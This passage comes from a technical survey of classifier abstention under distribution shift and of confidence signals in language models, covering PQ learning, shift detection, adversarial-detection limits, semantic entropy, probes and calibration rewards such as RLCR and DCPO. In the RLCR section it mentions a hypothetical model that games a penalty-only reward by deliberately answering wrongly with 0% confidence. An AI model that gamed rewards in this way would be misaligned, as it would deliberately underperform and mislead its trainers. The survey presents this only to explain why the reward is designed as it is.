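A learner that assumes a single cut-off answers almost the whole batch, because every cut-off that fits the training data lies very near 0.5 and so labels 1.5 as positive. If the learner assumes an interval instead, the intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 0.5 to 2 both fit the training data. If h is the interval from 0.5 to 1, the interval from 0.5 to 2 disagrees with it on 300 inputs, or 30% of the batch, and Rejectron rejects them.

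If the true rule is an interval that ends at 1.2, the learner that assumed a cut-off gets all 300 wrong. It can't detect this from the training data or the new inputs, because both kinds of rule fit the labels perfectly. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the region where the learner has no labels. A broader class makes that assumption more likely to hold but leads to more rejections. If the class contained every possible rule, some candidate would disagree with h on every input outside the training set, and Rejectron would reject nearly everything.

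The guarantee also covers the batch as a whole, not each input. If only one of the 1,000 inputs were near 1.5, the interval learner would stop without rejecting it, because a disagreement about one input affects only 0.1% of the batch, far below 5%.

### How much the system may decline

Rejections on the new data can exceed those on the old by at most the *total variation distance* between the distributions:

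rejection on Q ≤ rejection on P + TV(P, Q)

This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. GE machines produced about 80% of the Duke mammograms in the first section's example and none of those from Emory, so the distance between the two sets is at least 0.8. Even if the theorem's other conditions held, PQ learning would guarantee low error but allow a classifier trained at Duke to decline more than 80% of Emory's images.

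At Emory the other conditions fail too, because the theorem needs one true rule for both hospitals and their radiologists may label the same image differently. Some noise is tolerable, but it weakens the guarantee. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of the inputs from each source. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no learner can then guarantee that the error rate on the new data and the rejection rate on the old data are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

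They also tested the idea on classifiers trained on eight handwritten lower-case letters. Half of each test set consisted of familiar letters. The other half was capitals in one test and, in the other, thousands of near-copies of a few letters that the classifier had misread, each copy with one pixel slightly changed. A simplified version of the algorithm trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejected whatever was clearly from the test set. It achieved low error on both tests while rejecting few familiar letters. SelectiveNet, a network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the test with capitals and 77% on the test with near-copies.

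### Putting a price on abstention

PQ learning keeps two rates low, whereas Chow's rule weighs errors against abstentions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, extended Chow's approach to unknown shifts, with a cost of 1 for an error and d for an abstention. Their learner considers every rule in the class that fits the training data. It then chooses where to abstain so that the total cost on the new batch is as low as possible under the worst of these rules. This calculation needs only the training examples, the batch and the class, so the learner does not have to know P or Q. The expected cost per input is at most

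d × TV(P, Q) + 2v log₂(3n) / n

If d = 0.2, v = 1 and n = 10,000, and 10% of the new inputs come from a region absent from the training data while the rest follow P, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.003. A learner that knew which inputs came from the missing region and abstained only on those would also incur a loss of 0.02 from abstaining, plus the loss from ordinary errors. Not knowing the shift therefore adds little to the bound. The second term shrinks faster than Rejectron's bound because the learner does not have to limit rejections on P separately.

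When P and Q do not overlap, the first term equals d, the loss from always abstaining. The formula can also give too high a bound. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 0.5, the distance is 0.5, but every input from Q falls within the range P covers, and h's error rate can at most double. A refined version of the bound accounts for this and gives 0.006 instead of 0.103.

### Algorithms that finish in reasonable time

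Both methods assume a procedure that can find the best-fitting rule for any set of labels, including the contradictory ones in the artificial training set. For many simple classes, no efficient procedure is known. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for several standard classes, including rules that divide the inputs by one flat boundary. These learners assume that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. Without any such assumption, PQ learning is equivalent to another learning problem that researchers believe is intractable even for flat boundaries.

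Their algorithm repeatedly looks for regions where new inputs are far more common than the training distribution would allow, and rejects those regions. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improved the filter by also using the answers of the learned rule h, which are 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones:

1. Look for a simple polynomial p(x) for which the average of h(x)|p(x)| is much larger over the accepted new inputs than over the training distribution.
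2. If there is one, reject the inputs on which h(x)|p(x)| exceeds a suitable threshold.
3. Do the same with 1 − h(x) in place of h(x), and repeat until no such polynomial remains.

Each rejection removes a much larger share of the new inputs than of the old ones, so the filter loses few old inputs. When it stops, h's error on the accepted inputs is at most a multiple of its training error, plus terms that depend on how well any rule in the class can fit both sources.

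The main improvement is speed. One important class consists of rules that list s combinations of yes/no features and label an input positive if it matches any of them. The running time for this class is the number of features raised to a power that now grows with (log s)², compared with roughly √s in the best earlier algorithm.

The new filter can also handle labels that no rule fits perfectly, but the error bound rises quickly. Suppose the rule that best fits the old and new data together is wrong on 1% of training inputs, no other rule does better on those inputs, and the operator allows 10% of familiar inputs to be rejected. The bound adds that rule's training error to the lowest training error of any rule, also 1%, and divides the sum by the rejection rate, so it allows errors on up to 20% of the new inputs.

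### A practical test for harmful shift

None of these efficient algorithms applies to deep networks. For those, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned Rejectron's central step into a statistical test, the Detectron. Rejectron itself handles only two classes, needs an enormous artificial training set, and has no safeguard against overfitting. A large network can learn to contradict h on almost any small batch, even a familiar one. The Detectron therefore measures whether contradiction is easier to learn on the new batch than on familiar data:

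1. Train a network to fit the original training data while contradicting h on the new batch. Give the whole batch less weight than one training example, and stop if accuracy on held-out familiar data drops by more than 5%.
2. Train up to four more networks in the same way, each on the new inputs that the earlier ones did not contradict.
3. Record the share of the batch that any of them contradicted.
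4. Repeat the procedure on 100 familiar batches of the same size, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than 95% of theirs.

Ginsberg and colleagues also tested a version that uses the uncertainty of the networks' averaged predictions instead of the share contradicted. The table shows how often this version detected a shift that had reduced accuracy, followed by the best result from seven rival methods. All eight methods had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

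| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of CIFAR-10's classes | 35%, 33% | 56%, 52% | 92%, 74% |
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 97%, 42% | 100%, 62% | 100%, 89% |
| Heart-disease records from a different health system | 45%, 15% | 88%, 51% | 100%, 98% |

A hospital could thus learn from ten unlabelled slides that its classifier probably needs retraining. But the alarm applies to the whole batch, so the operator can use it to decide to withdraw the model but not to choose which cases to decline. The test also cannot detect a change in the labelling rule, since it has no new labels. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it may miss harmful shifts when the model comes from an inadequate class of functions. The learner that assumed a single cut-off had this problem, because all the cut-offs that fit its training data classify 1.5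 the same way.

When Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, their test quickly raised an alarm on photographs of other people. Such an alarm can protect those people from a poor model, but they still lack a good one. Ginsberg and colleagues say the test should not be an excuse for not collecting more diverse data, and Kalai and Kanade give a similar warning about abstention.

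### When OOD detection cannot be learned

All the guarantees so far use unlabelled inputs from the new source. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what a detector can achieve with only familiar data. They define a situation as a pair of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. OOD detection is *learnable* for a family of situations if there is a single algorithm that, in every situation in the family, approaches the performance of the best detector in its class as the amount of familiar data grows.

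If the family includes every possible situation, OOD detection is not learnable for any nontrivial class, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose one kind of image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, about 95% of these images are familiar, and the detector should accept them. If 90% are unfamiliar, only about 2% of these images are familiar, and the detector should reject them. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which decision is right.

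Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this holds for classes of finite VC dimension, although finite VC dimension normally makes classification learnable. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this result by removing the restriction on the class. They also disproved an earlier conjecture of Fang and colleagues using a very simple class, in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. If all the unfamiliar inputs equal the missing number, a finite sample of familiar inputs is not enough to identify it.

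When a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in every situation where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. With α = 10%, the limit is 9%. A detector that accepts everything is wrong 10% of the time, so the best possible guarantee is at most one percentage point better.

More can be proved if the developer knows something about the shift. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will accept more of the familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri call this success *non-uniform* because the number of examples needed depends on the unknown distribution. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, success is *uniform*, which means the developer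 can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. They obtained similar results for distributions that don't overlap when either density changes only gradually, which prevents most unfamiliar inputs from being concentrated right next to familiar ones.

Those calculations can still require an impossible number of examples. If the familiar inputs fill a space with 100 features, each feature's range is divided into tenths, and the detector needs an example for every combination, it needs 10¹⁰⁰ examples. Fang and colleagues proved that for fully connected neural networks, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but the number can again be enormous, since a colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels can take 256³⁰⁷² forms.

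Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. That fits the benchmark results, where detectors did much better on images from other domains than on new classes from the same domain. But a radiologist cannot tell the developer how far an unfamiliar kind of mass margin will lie from the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

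### Detecting adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting such inputs is only slightly easier than classifying them correctly. Many researchers had hoped for a larger advantage, the same hope that makes abstention attractive in general.

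A classifier is robust on an input, up to distance e, if it gives the right answer for every version of the input within that distance. A classifier that can also reject, which Tramèr calls a detector, has an easier task. It must answer the original correctly, but for each altered version it may either answer correctly or reject. Tramèr showed how to turn any detector that is robust up to distance e into a classifier that is robust up to e/2. Given a possibly altered input z, the new classifier works as follows:

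1. Run the detector on z. If it answers, return that answer.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within e/2 of z for one that the detector does not reject, and return its answer for that input.

Suppose z is within e/2 of an original x on which the detector is robust. The search will find at least one input, because x is within e/2 of z and the detector does not abstain on x. Any input the search finds is within e/2 + e/2 = e of x, so the detector's label for it must be the right label for x. The new classifier is therefore robust on at least as large a share of inputs as the detector, though only up to distance e/2. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

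Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to e/2 becomes a detector robust up to e if it rejects every input within e/2 of one that it classifies differently. By this measure, allowing a system to abstain only doubles the size of the alterations it can withstand.

The search in step 2 is infeasible for a large network, so the construction does not give a practical classifier. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the standard training method already makes networks robust on all their training images, but this robustness does not carry over to new images. If Tramèr is right, a very good detector would imply a breakthrough in robust classification.

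Tramèr used this implication to check 14 published detectors. For 12, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One detector for CIFAR-10 reportedly handled at least 75% of images correctly under alterations up to distance 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at distance 1.45, where the best existing one reached 30%. Another detector, for handwritten digits, supposedly withstood alterations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

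The likely explanation is weak testing. Most of the developers had tried their detectors only on fixed sets of attacks, not on attacks designed to evade the detector. Other researchers later defeated several of these detectors. Where developers had proved their results mathematically, the numbers closely matched the theorem. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% for alterations up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and one detector had 37% for alterations up to 8/255.

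The theorem applies only to small changes to inputs that have a right answer, so it doesn't cover new classes. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two steps of e/2 never add up to more than e, and the usual measure for visible patches added to an image lacks this property.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

Rejectron's guarantee holds against an adversary who knows h and can alter inputs as much as they like. It is not obvious how that can be true if detecting even small alterations is nearly as hard as classifying them, and if OOD detection is often unlearnable. The answer is that the theorems set different tasks:

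| | PQ learning | OOD detection | Adversarial detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs seen before the system fixes what to reject | An unlabelled batch | None | None |
| Goal | Few wrong answers in the batch | Separate new inputs from old ones | Be right or abstain on every small alteration of an input |
| Assumption about the true rule | It belongs to a known, limited class | None | None |

PQ learning differs from OOD detection mostly because it uses the batch. Suppose every number from 0 to 1 has a positive label except one, which never appears in training, so the training data cannot identify it. If that number makes up 100 of 1,000 new inputs, a rule that labels only that number negative fits the training data as well as h does but disagrees with h on 10% of the batch. With ε at 5%, that is enough disagreement for Rejectron to reject the number. PQ learning also counts only wrong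 answers, so accepting an unfamiliar input is not an error if the system classifies it correctly, although it would count as one for an OOD detector.

Tramèr's construction fails on Rejectron because the search in step 2 examines neighbours of the altered input that were never in the batch. Rejectron's rejection rule is fitted to one batch, and its guarantee bounds only the average error on that batch or on further inputs from the same source. A robust detector has to work for every alteration.

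Rare attacks can also succeed without changing the average much. Even for a single cut-off, the version of Rejectron's bound that covers adversaries permits more than 500 wrong answers in a batch of 10,000. The guarantee would protect against a spammer who needs thousands of copies of an image to get through, but not against an attacker who needs only one success.

The impossibility theorems for OOD detection hold however much computing power the developer has, because the developer lacks the necessary information. Under Tramèr's theorem, a practical detector could exist even if the equivalent classifier is too slow to use. In PQ learning, the learner has enough information, but the general algorithms rely on a fitting procedure that may be computationally infeasible, and the efficient ones need a well-behaved training distribution.

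The positive results therefore suit systems that can wait for a batch of inputs or revise their answers later. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an offensive-image detector once a day and sending its rejections to a person, or going back over lung scans to recognise a disease that has already begun to spread. A system that must act on each input as it arrives has a harder problem. Earlier work showed that a learner receiving arbitrary inputs one at a time cannot learn even intervals on a line, although it is told the right answer immediately after each input.

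## How language models signal uncertainty

Operators of a language model usually need a confidence score for each answer as it arrives, so they cannot wait for a batch. Researchers obtain this score from the probabilities of the words the model writes, a numerical confidence rating that the model generates for its own answer, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or a predictor trained on the model's past successes and failures. They cannot just use the probability of a top class, because the model writes free text and one answer can take many forms.

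### Four signals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | question) = Πᵢ P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives a score for the whole answer. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95% scores 68%. Longer answers tend to score lower because they multiply more probabilities, so some researchers take the average instead, which is 88% here. For multiple-choice questions, they compare only the probabilities of the tokens for the option letters, rescaled to add up to 1.

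Token probabilities require no extra computation, but they measure how likely a piece of text is, not how likely it is to be true. If a fact has two common wordings, the model may split the probability between them. Written reasoning also distorts token probabilities, because once a model has written that the answer must be C, it gives the letter C a probability near 1, however poor the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to test token probabilities alongside stated confidence and encountered this distortion.

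Stated confidence is a probability or verbal hedge that the model writes about its own answer. Users can get it just by asking in the prompt, even when a company does not release its model's token probabilities. The stated probabilities tend to be coarse. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On one of their tests, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering.

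A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to each of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each answer fixed and asked in several equivalent ways for the probability that it was right. Changing the wording moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold, so a system that abstains below that threshold would have answered or declined those questions depending on the wording.

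To measure agreement, the operator asks the same question several more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The score is the share of the K extra answers that match the first:

agreement = (number of matching answers) / K

This works poorly if "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as different answers. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. In its simplest version, p(g) is the share of answers in group g, and

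semantic entropy = −Σ_g p(g) ln p(g)

The table applies this to five answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Answers | Size of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Canberra, in the ACT", "Sydney", "The capital is Sydney" | 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, Hobart | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |
| Five wordings of "Canberra" | 5 | 0 |
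| Five wordings of "Sydney" | 5 | 0 |

Without the grouping, the first row would also score 1.61, because no two of its answers use the same words.

For the fourth signal, the developer collects questions that the model has already attempted, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a predictor on the results. The predictor can be a second language model that reads the question and the answer. A much cheaper kind is a *linear probe*, which uses the vector h of numbers that the model computes internally while processing the text:

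confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−v · h))

Training on labelled examples sets the weights v. The model already computes h, so a probe adds almost no computation per question. However, the labelled examples come from a particular distribution, so a probe may have the same problems that earlier sections described for classifiers.

### Errors that every sample repeats

The last row of the semantic entropy table shows a wrong answer with a perfect score. Agreement among samples shows that a model gives the same answer consistently, which is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that the model's wrong answers vary. The samples all come from the same network, so if training has left it with a 97% probability of naming Sydney, five samples will all name Sydney 86% of the time, and further samples will mostly repeat the mistake. Deep ensembles have some protection against this because their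 members are trained separately.

Meyer and colleagues found such repeated errors in both models they tested. In four of DeepSeek Flash's nine mistakes and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. Agreement ranked answers much worse than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, compared with 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because the models made so few mistakes, and three extra samples allow only four possible agreement scores, which produces many ties.

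The same study shows that grading errors can inflate measured overconfidence, because a right answer marked wrong looks like a confident mistake. The researchers checked every apparent error by hand and found that some answers were right but did not match the answer key. After they made corrections and removed one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

Agreement does better in mathematics, perhaps because there are more ways to go wrong. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to predict whether it could solve a problem, and compared several signals on it. They scored each signal by macro-F1, which rewards both attempting the problems the model can solve and delegating the rest. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78, semantic entropy 0.75, and the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76. The trained model scored 0.80 without writing any answers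 first.

### Predicting success on new tasks

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which studied two measures of confidence. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether an answer it has just given is true. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, which it is trained to predict before writing anything. Large models could partly predict which questions they could answer correctly. The P(IK) predictor also worked to some extent on new kinds of task, but it was less well calibrated there.

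Yang and colleagues provide some of the more encouraging recent evidence on transfer. They took small models trained on maths or science to decide whether to attempt or delegate a problem, and tested them on 722 programming problems without further training. Before any training, the two sizes of model attempted every problem, which gave macro-F1 scores of 0.36 and 0.41. The best transferred versions scored 0.64 and 0.63. They still attempted 83% to 92% of the problems, although a single attempt succeeded on only 57% to 68%.

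Such a model might only have learned which problems are hard for language models in general. To test this, the researchers measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each programming problem. With OLMoE's success rate held constant, the trained models' decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates. With the trained models' own success rates held constant, the correlation with OLMoE's success rate was only 0.04 to 0.09. The decisions therefore contain a modest amount of information about the particular model.

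Transfer was weaker in other directions. After training on maths, Qwen3-4B had a macro-F1 of 0.51 on science questions, compared with 0.42 before training and 0.64 for a version trained on science.

### Hard questions and missing evidence

The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on average, with a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy was 59%, and underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, which were easier for them. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the *hard-easy effect*.

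These tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence changed by five to six points for every ten-point change in the actual probability.

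The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that responds too weakly to difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This matters under distribution shift because a shift usually makes questions harder. Stated confidence may fall, but by less than accuracy does, so an operator who chose a confidence threshold on easier questions will get more errors than expected.

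The stated confidence of reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, the oldest model in the study, barely changed with difficulty. But LifeEval makes difficulty unusually easy to see, since one year is obviously a narrower target than 20. An unfamiliar question may contain no such clue about how difficult it is.

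Ortiz tested a different kind of difficulty by removing frames from the video questions described earlier. With a third of the frames, Gemini's mean stated confidence fell only from 83.2% to 80.4%, and its mean token probability rose slightly, from 87.0% to 87.6%. For example, when asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down, Gemini answered correctly with 100% confidence from the full set of frames, but incorrectly with 70% confidence from six frames.

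However, the error rate also rose by only 3.8 points, so stated confidence followed most of the change. Token probabilities followed accuracy less closely. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean token probability fell by only one point.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Training can improve confidence scores considerably, but the scores may improve for a different reason on unfamiliar questions. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They adjusted each model and added a linear probe that produced a confidence score before the model answered. The training target was the probability that the original model assigned to the correct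 option. On topics left out of training, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the models stated before training.

The researchers then asked what the trained confidence was actually tracking. The alternative to accuracy was *output consistency*, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, whether or not that option is right. With M options and a probability pⱼ for option j, it is

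consistency = 1 + (Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / ln M

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. Its accuracy on the question is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it is wrong.

On medical questions about new topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was confident on questions it reliably got right and also on many it reliably got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

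Similarity to the training questions seems to explain the difference. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, while medical topics such as ophthalmology had no close match in training. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence also tracked consistency. Across all the test questions, the less a question resembled anything in training, the closer confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy. Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

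Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how well it does on particular topics only from its results on those topics, whereas it can detect how strongly it favours an answer on any question. This is a serious problem for the signal premise. Far from its training data, a predictor trained on right and wrong answers provides roughly the same information as repeated sampling. It needs less computation, but it also misses errors that the model repeats across samples. The experiment covers only small models choosing among fixed options without written reasoning, so larger models may do more.

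Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because a model that delegates when it has no settled answer could improve its decisions on programming problems and still attempt the ones it gets wrong every time.

### Predicting whether code is correct

Computer programs allow a stricter check, because running a program against tests shows whether it works. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge whether each was correct by answering "Yes" or "No". These verdicts were only 57% to 74% accurate when working and faulty programs were weighted equally, so the researchers looked for signals of when a verdict could be trusted.

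The predictors were trained on one of three programming languages (Python, C++ and Java) and tested on another. They were also transferred between two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which contains programming-contest puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the predictors' AUROC for recognising when Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were correct.

| Signal | Same language | New language | Contest puzzles to practical tasks | Practical tasks to contest puzzles |
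|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Probe on the full internal state | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Probe on six selected directions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The full probe was clearly better than the verdict's probability on familiar data. It lost most of that lead in a new language and did about as well as guessing on a new benchmark. The verdict's probability performed about the same across languages because it needs almost no training, but it was never very good.

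The method in the third row searches for the part of the internal state that controls the verdict. The researchers copied components of the state from one program's run into another's and searched for the six directions that made the second verdict match the first. A probe restricted to these directions kept most of its accuracy in a new language, but probes on six random directions did not. The method had no significant advantage for gpt-oss-20b. In some of that model's layers, copying the directions changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but the directions carried almost no information about whether the verdict was right.

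Predicting whether the program itself worked was easier, and those predictors held up much better when the benchmark changed, mainly because they recognised difficult problems. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem in a new language, the predictors' AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64. They can therefore help a system decide which tasks to hand over, but are little use for choosing among several attempts at one task. Agreement among the attempts was not consistently better than signals from a single judgement.

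### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

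R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average score is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that its answer is right and q is its stated confidence. The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when the two are equal. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a less likely one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

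Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence. The penalty also has to be bounded. If the logarithmic loss replaced the squared error, a model that gave the 60% answer with accurate confidence would earn −0.07 on average, less than the 0 it would earn for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

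Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on six other collections of trivia, maths, science and common-sense questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Other collections: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
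|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 53%, 0.54 | 53.3%, 40%, 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0%, 37%, 0.50 | 53.9%, 46%, 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model predicting confidence | 63.0%, 7%, 0.66 | 53.9%, 24%, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 3%, 0.69 | 56.2%, 21%, 0.68 |

On familiar questions, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was 21%, which was less than half that of ordinary reinforcement learning but seven times RLCR's error on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues describe calibration outside the training domain as often poor in absolute terms. When the model gave several incompatible answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

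Ranking quality held up much better, with an average AUROC of 0.68 on the other collections. An operator could therefore still use the scores to choose which answers to decline, but a threshold set on HotpotQA would not give the intended error rate there. The written analysis accounts for only part of the benefit. Without it, RLCR's calibration error on the other collections rose from 21% to 26%, while adding an analysis to the ordinary model reduced its error only from 46% to 39%.

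### Conflicting gradients

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) object that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration creates a conflict in training. They assume that responses with higher confidence are more often right. A training step that makes right responses more likely then also raises average confidence, and a step that lowers average confidence makes right responses less likely. For an overconfident model, the gradient for accuracy (the direction in which a training step changes the model's parameters to improve accuracy) therefore points partly against the gradient for calibration.

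This is compatible with the calculation above, which describes the best policy under the reward but not how easily training can reach it. In practice, RLCR seems to lower accuracy modestly. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths contest, Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Across five maths tests, RLCR averaged 56.5% and ordinary reinforcement learning 57.4%, though the ordinary model reached 60.4% when it did not also have to state a confidence. On three programming tests, RLCR averaged 48.2%, compared with 51.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

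The proposed fix, DCPO, rewards the two parts of each response separately. The tokens of the reasoning and answer learn only from correctness, and the confidence tokens learn only from how close the stated number is to a target. The target mixes two quantities:

target = λ × (share of attempts at this question that were right) + (1 − λ) × c

DCPO trains the model's confidence towards a target that combines the success rate across a group of attempts with whether the particular attempt was right. The group rate makes the target less noisy, and the individual result teaches the model to distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. If two of eight attempts are right and the two quantities have equal weight (λ = 0.5), the target is 62.5% for the right answers and 12.5% for the wrong ones. Across all eight attempts, the targets average 25%, the actual success rate. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy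 on the maths tests with a calibration error of 12.8%, compared with 13.9% for RLCR and 37.2% for ordinary training. When Ma and colleagues kept the mixed target but used a joint reward for accuracy and calibration, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled.

### Confidence that bunches on a few values

Separating the rewards does not help if the model rarely gives a low confidence score. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence score below 50%, and even wrong answers were usually given one of a few high scores.

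Reinforcement learning has difficulty changing this because it learns only from what the model happens to write. If the model states confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the update to that value's logit is

πᵢ × (average reward for value i − average reward overall)

A confidence value that appears once in 1,000 responses gets an update at most about a thousandth of the largest possible difference in reward, even if it is the right value. In an RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but ranking quality did not improve, because the model had learned to shift between a few common numbers until the average was about right. The model also showed a strong hard-easy effect, with accuracy 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one but mean confidence only 9.7% lower.

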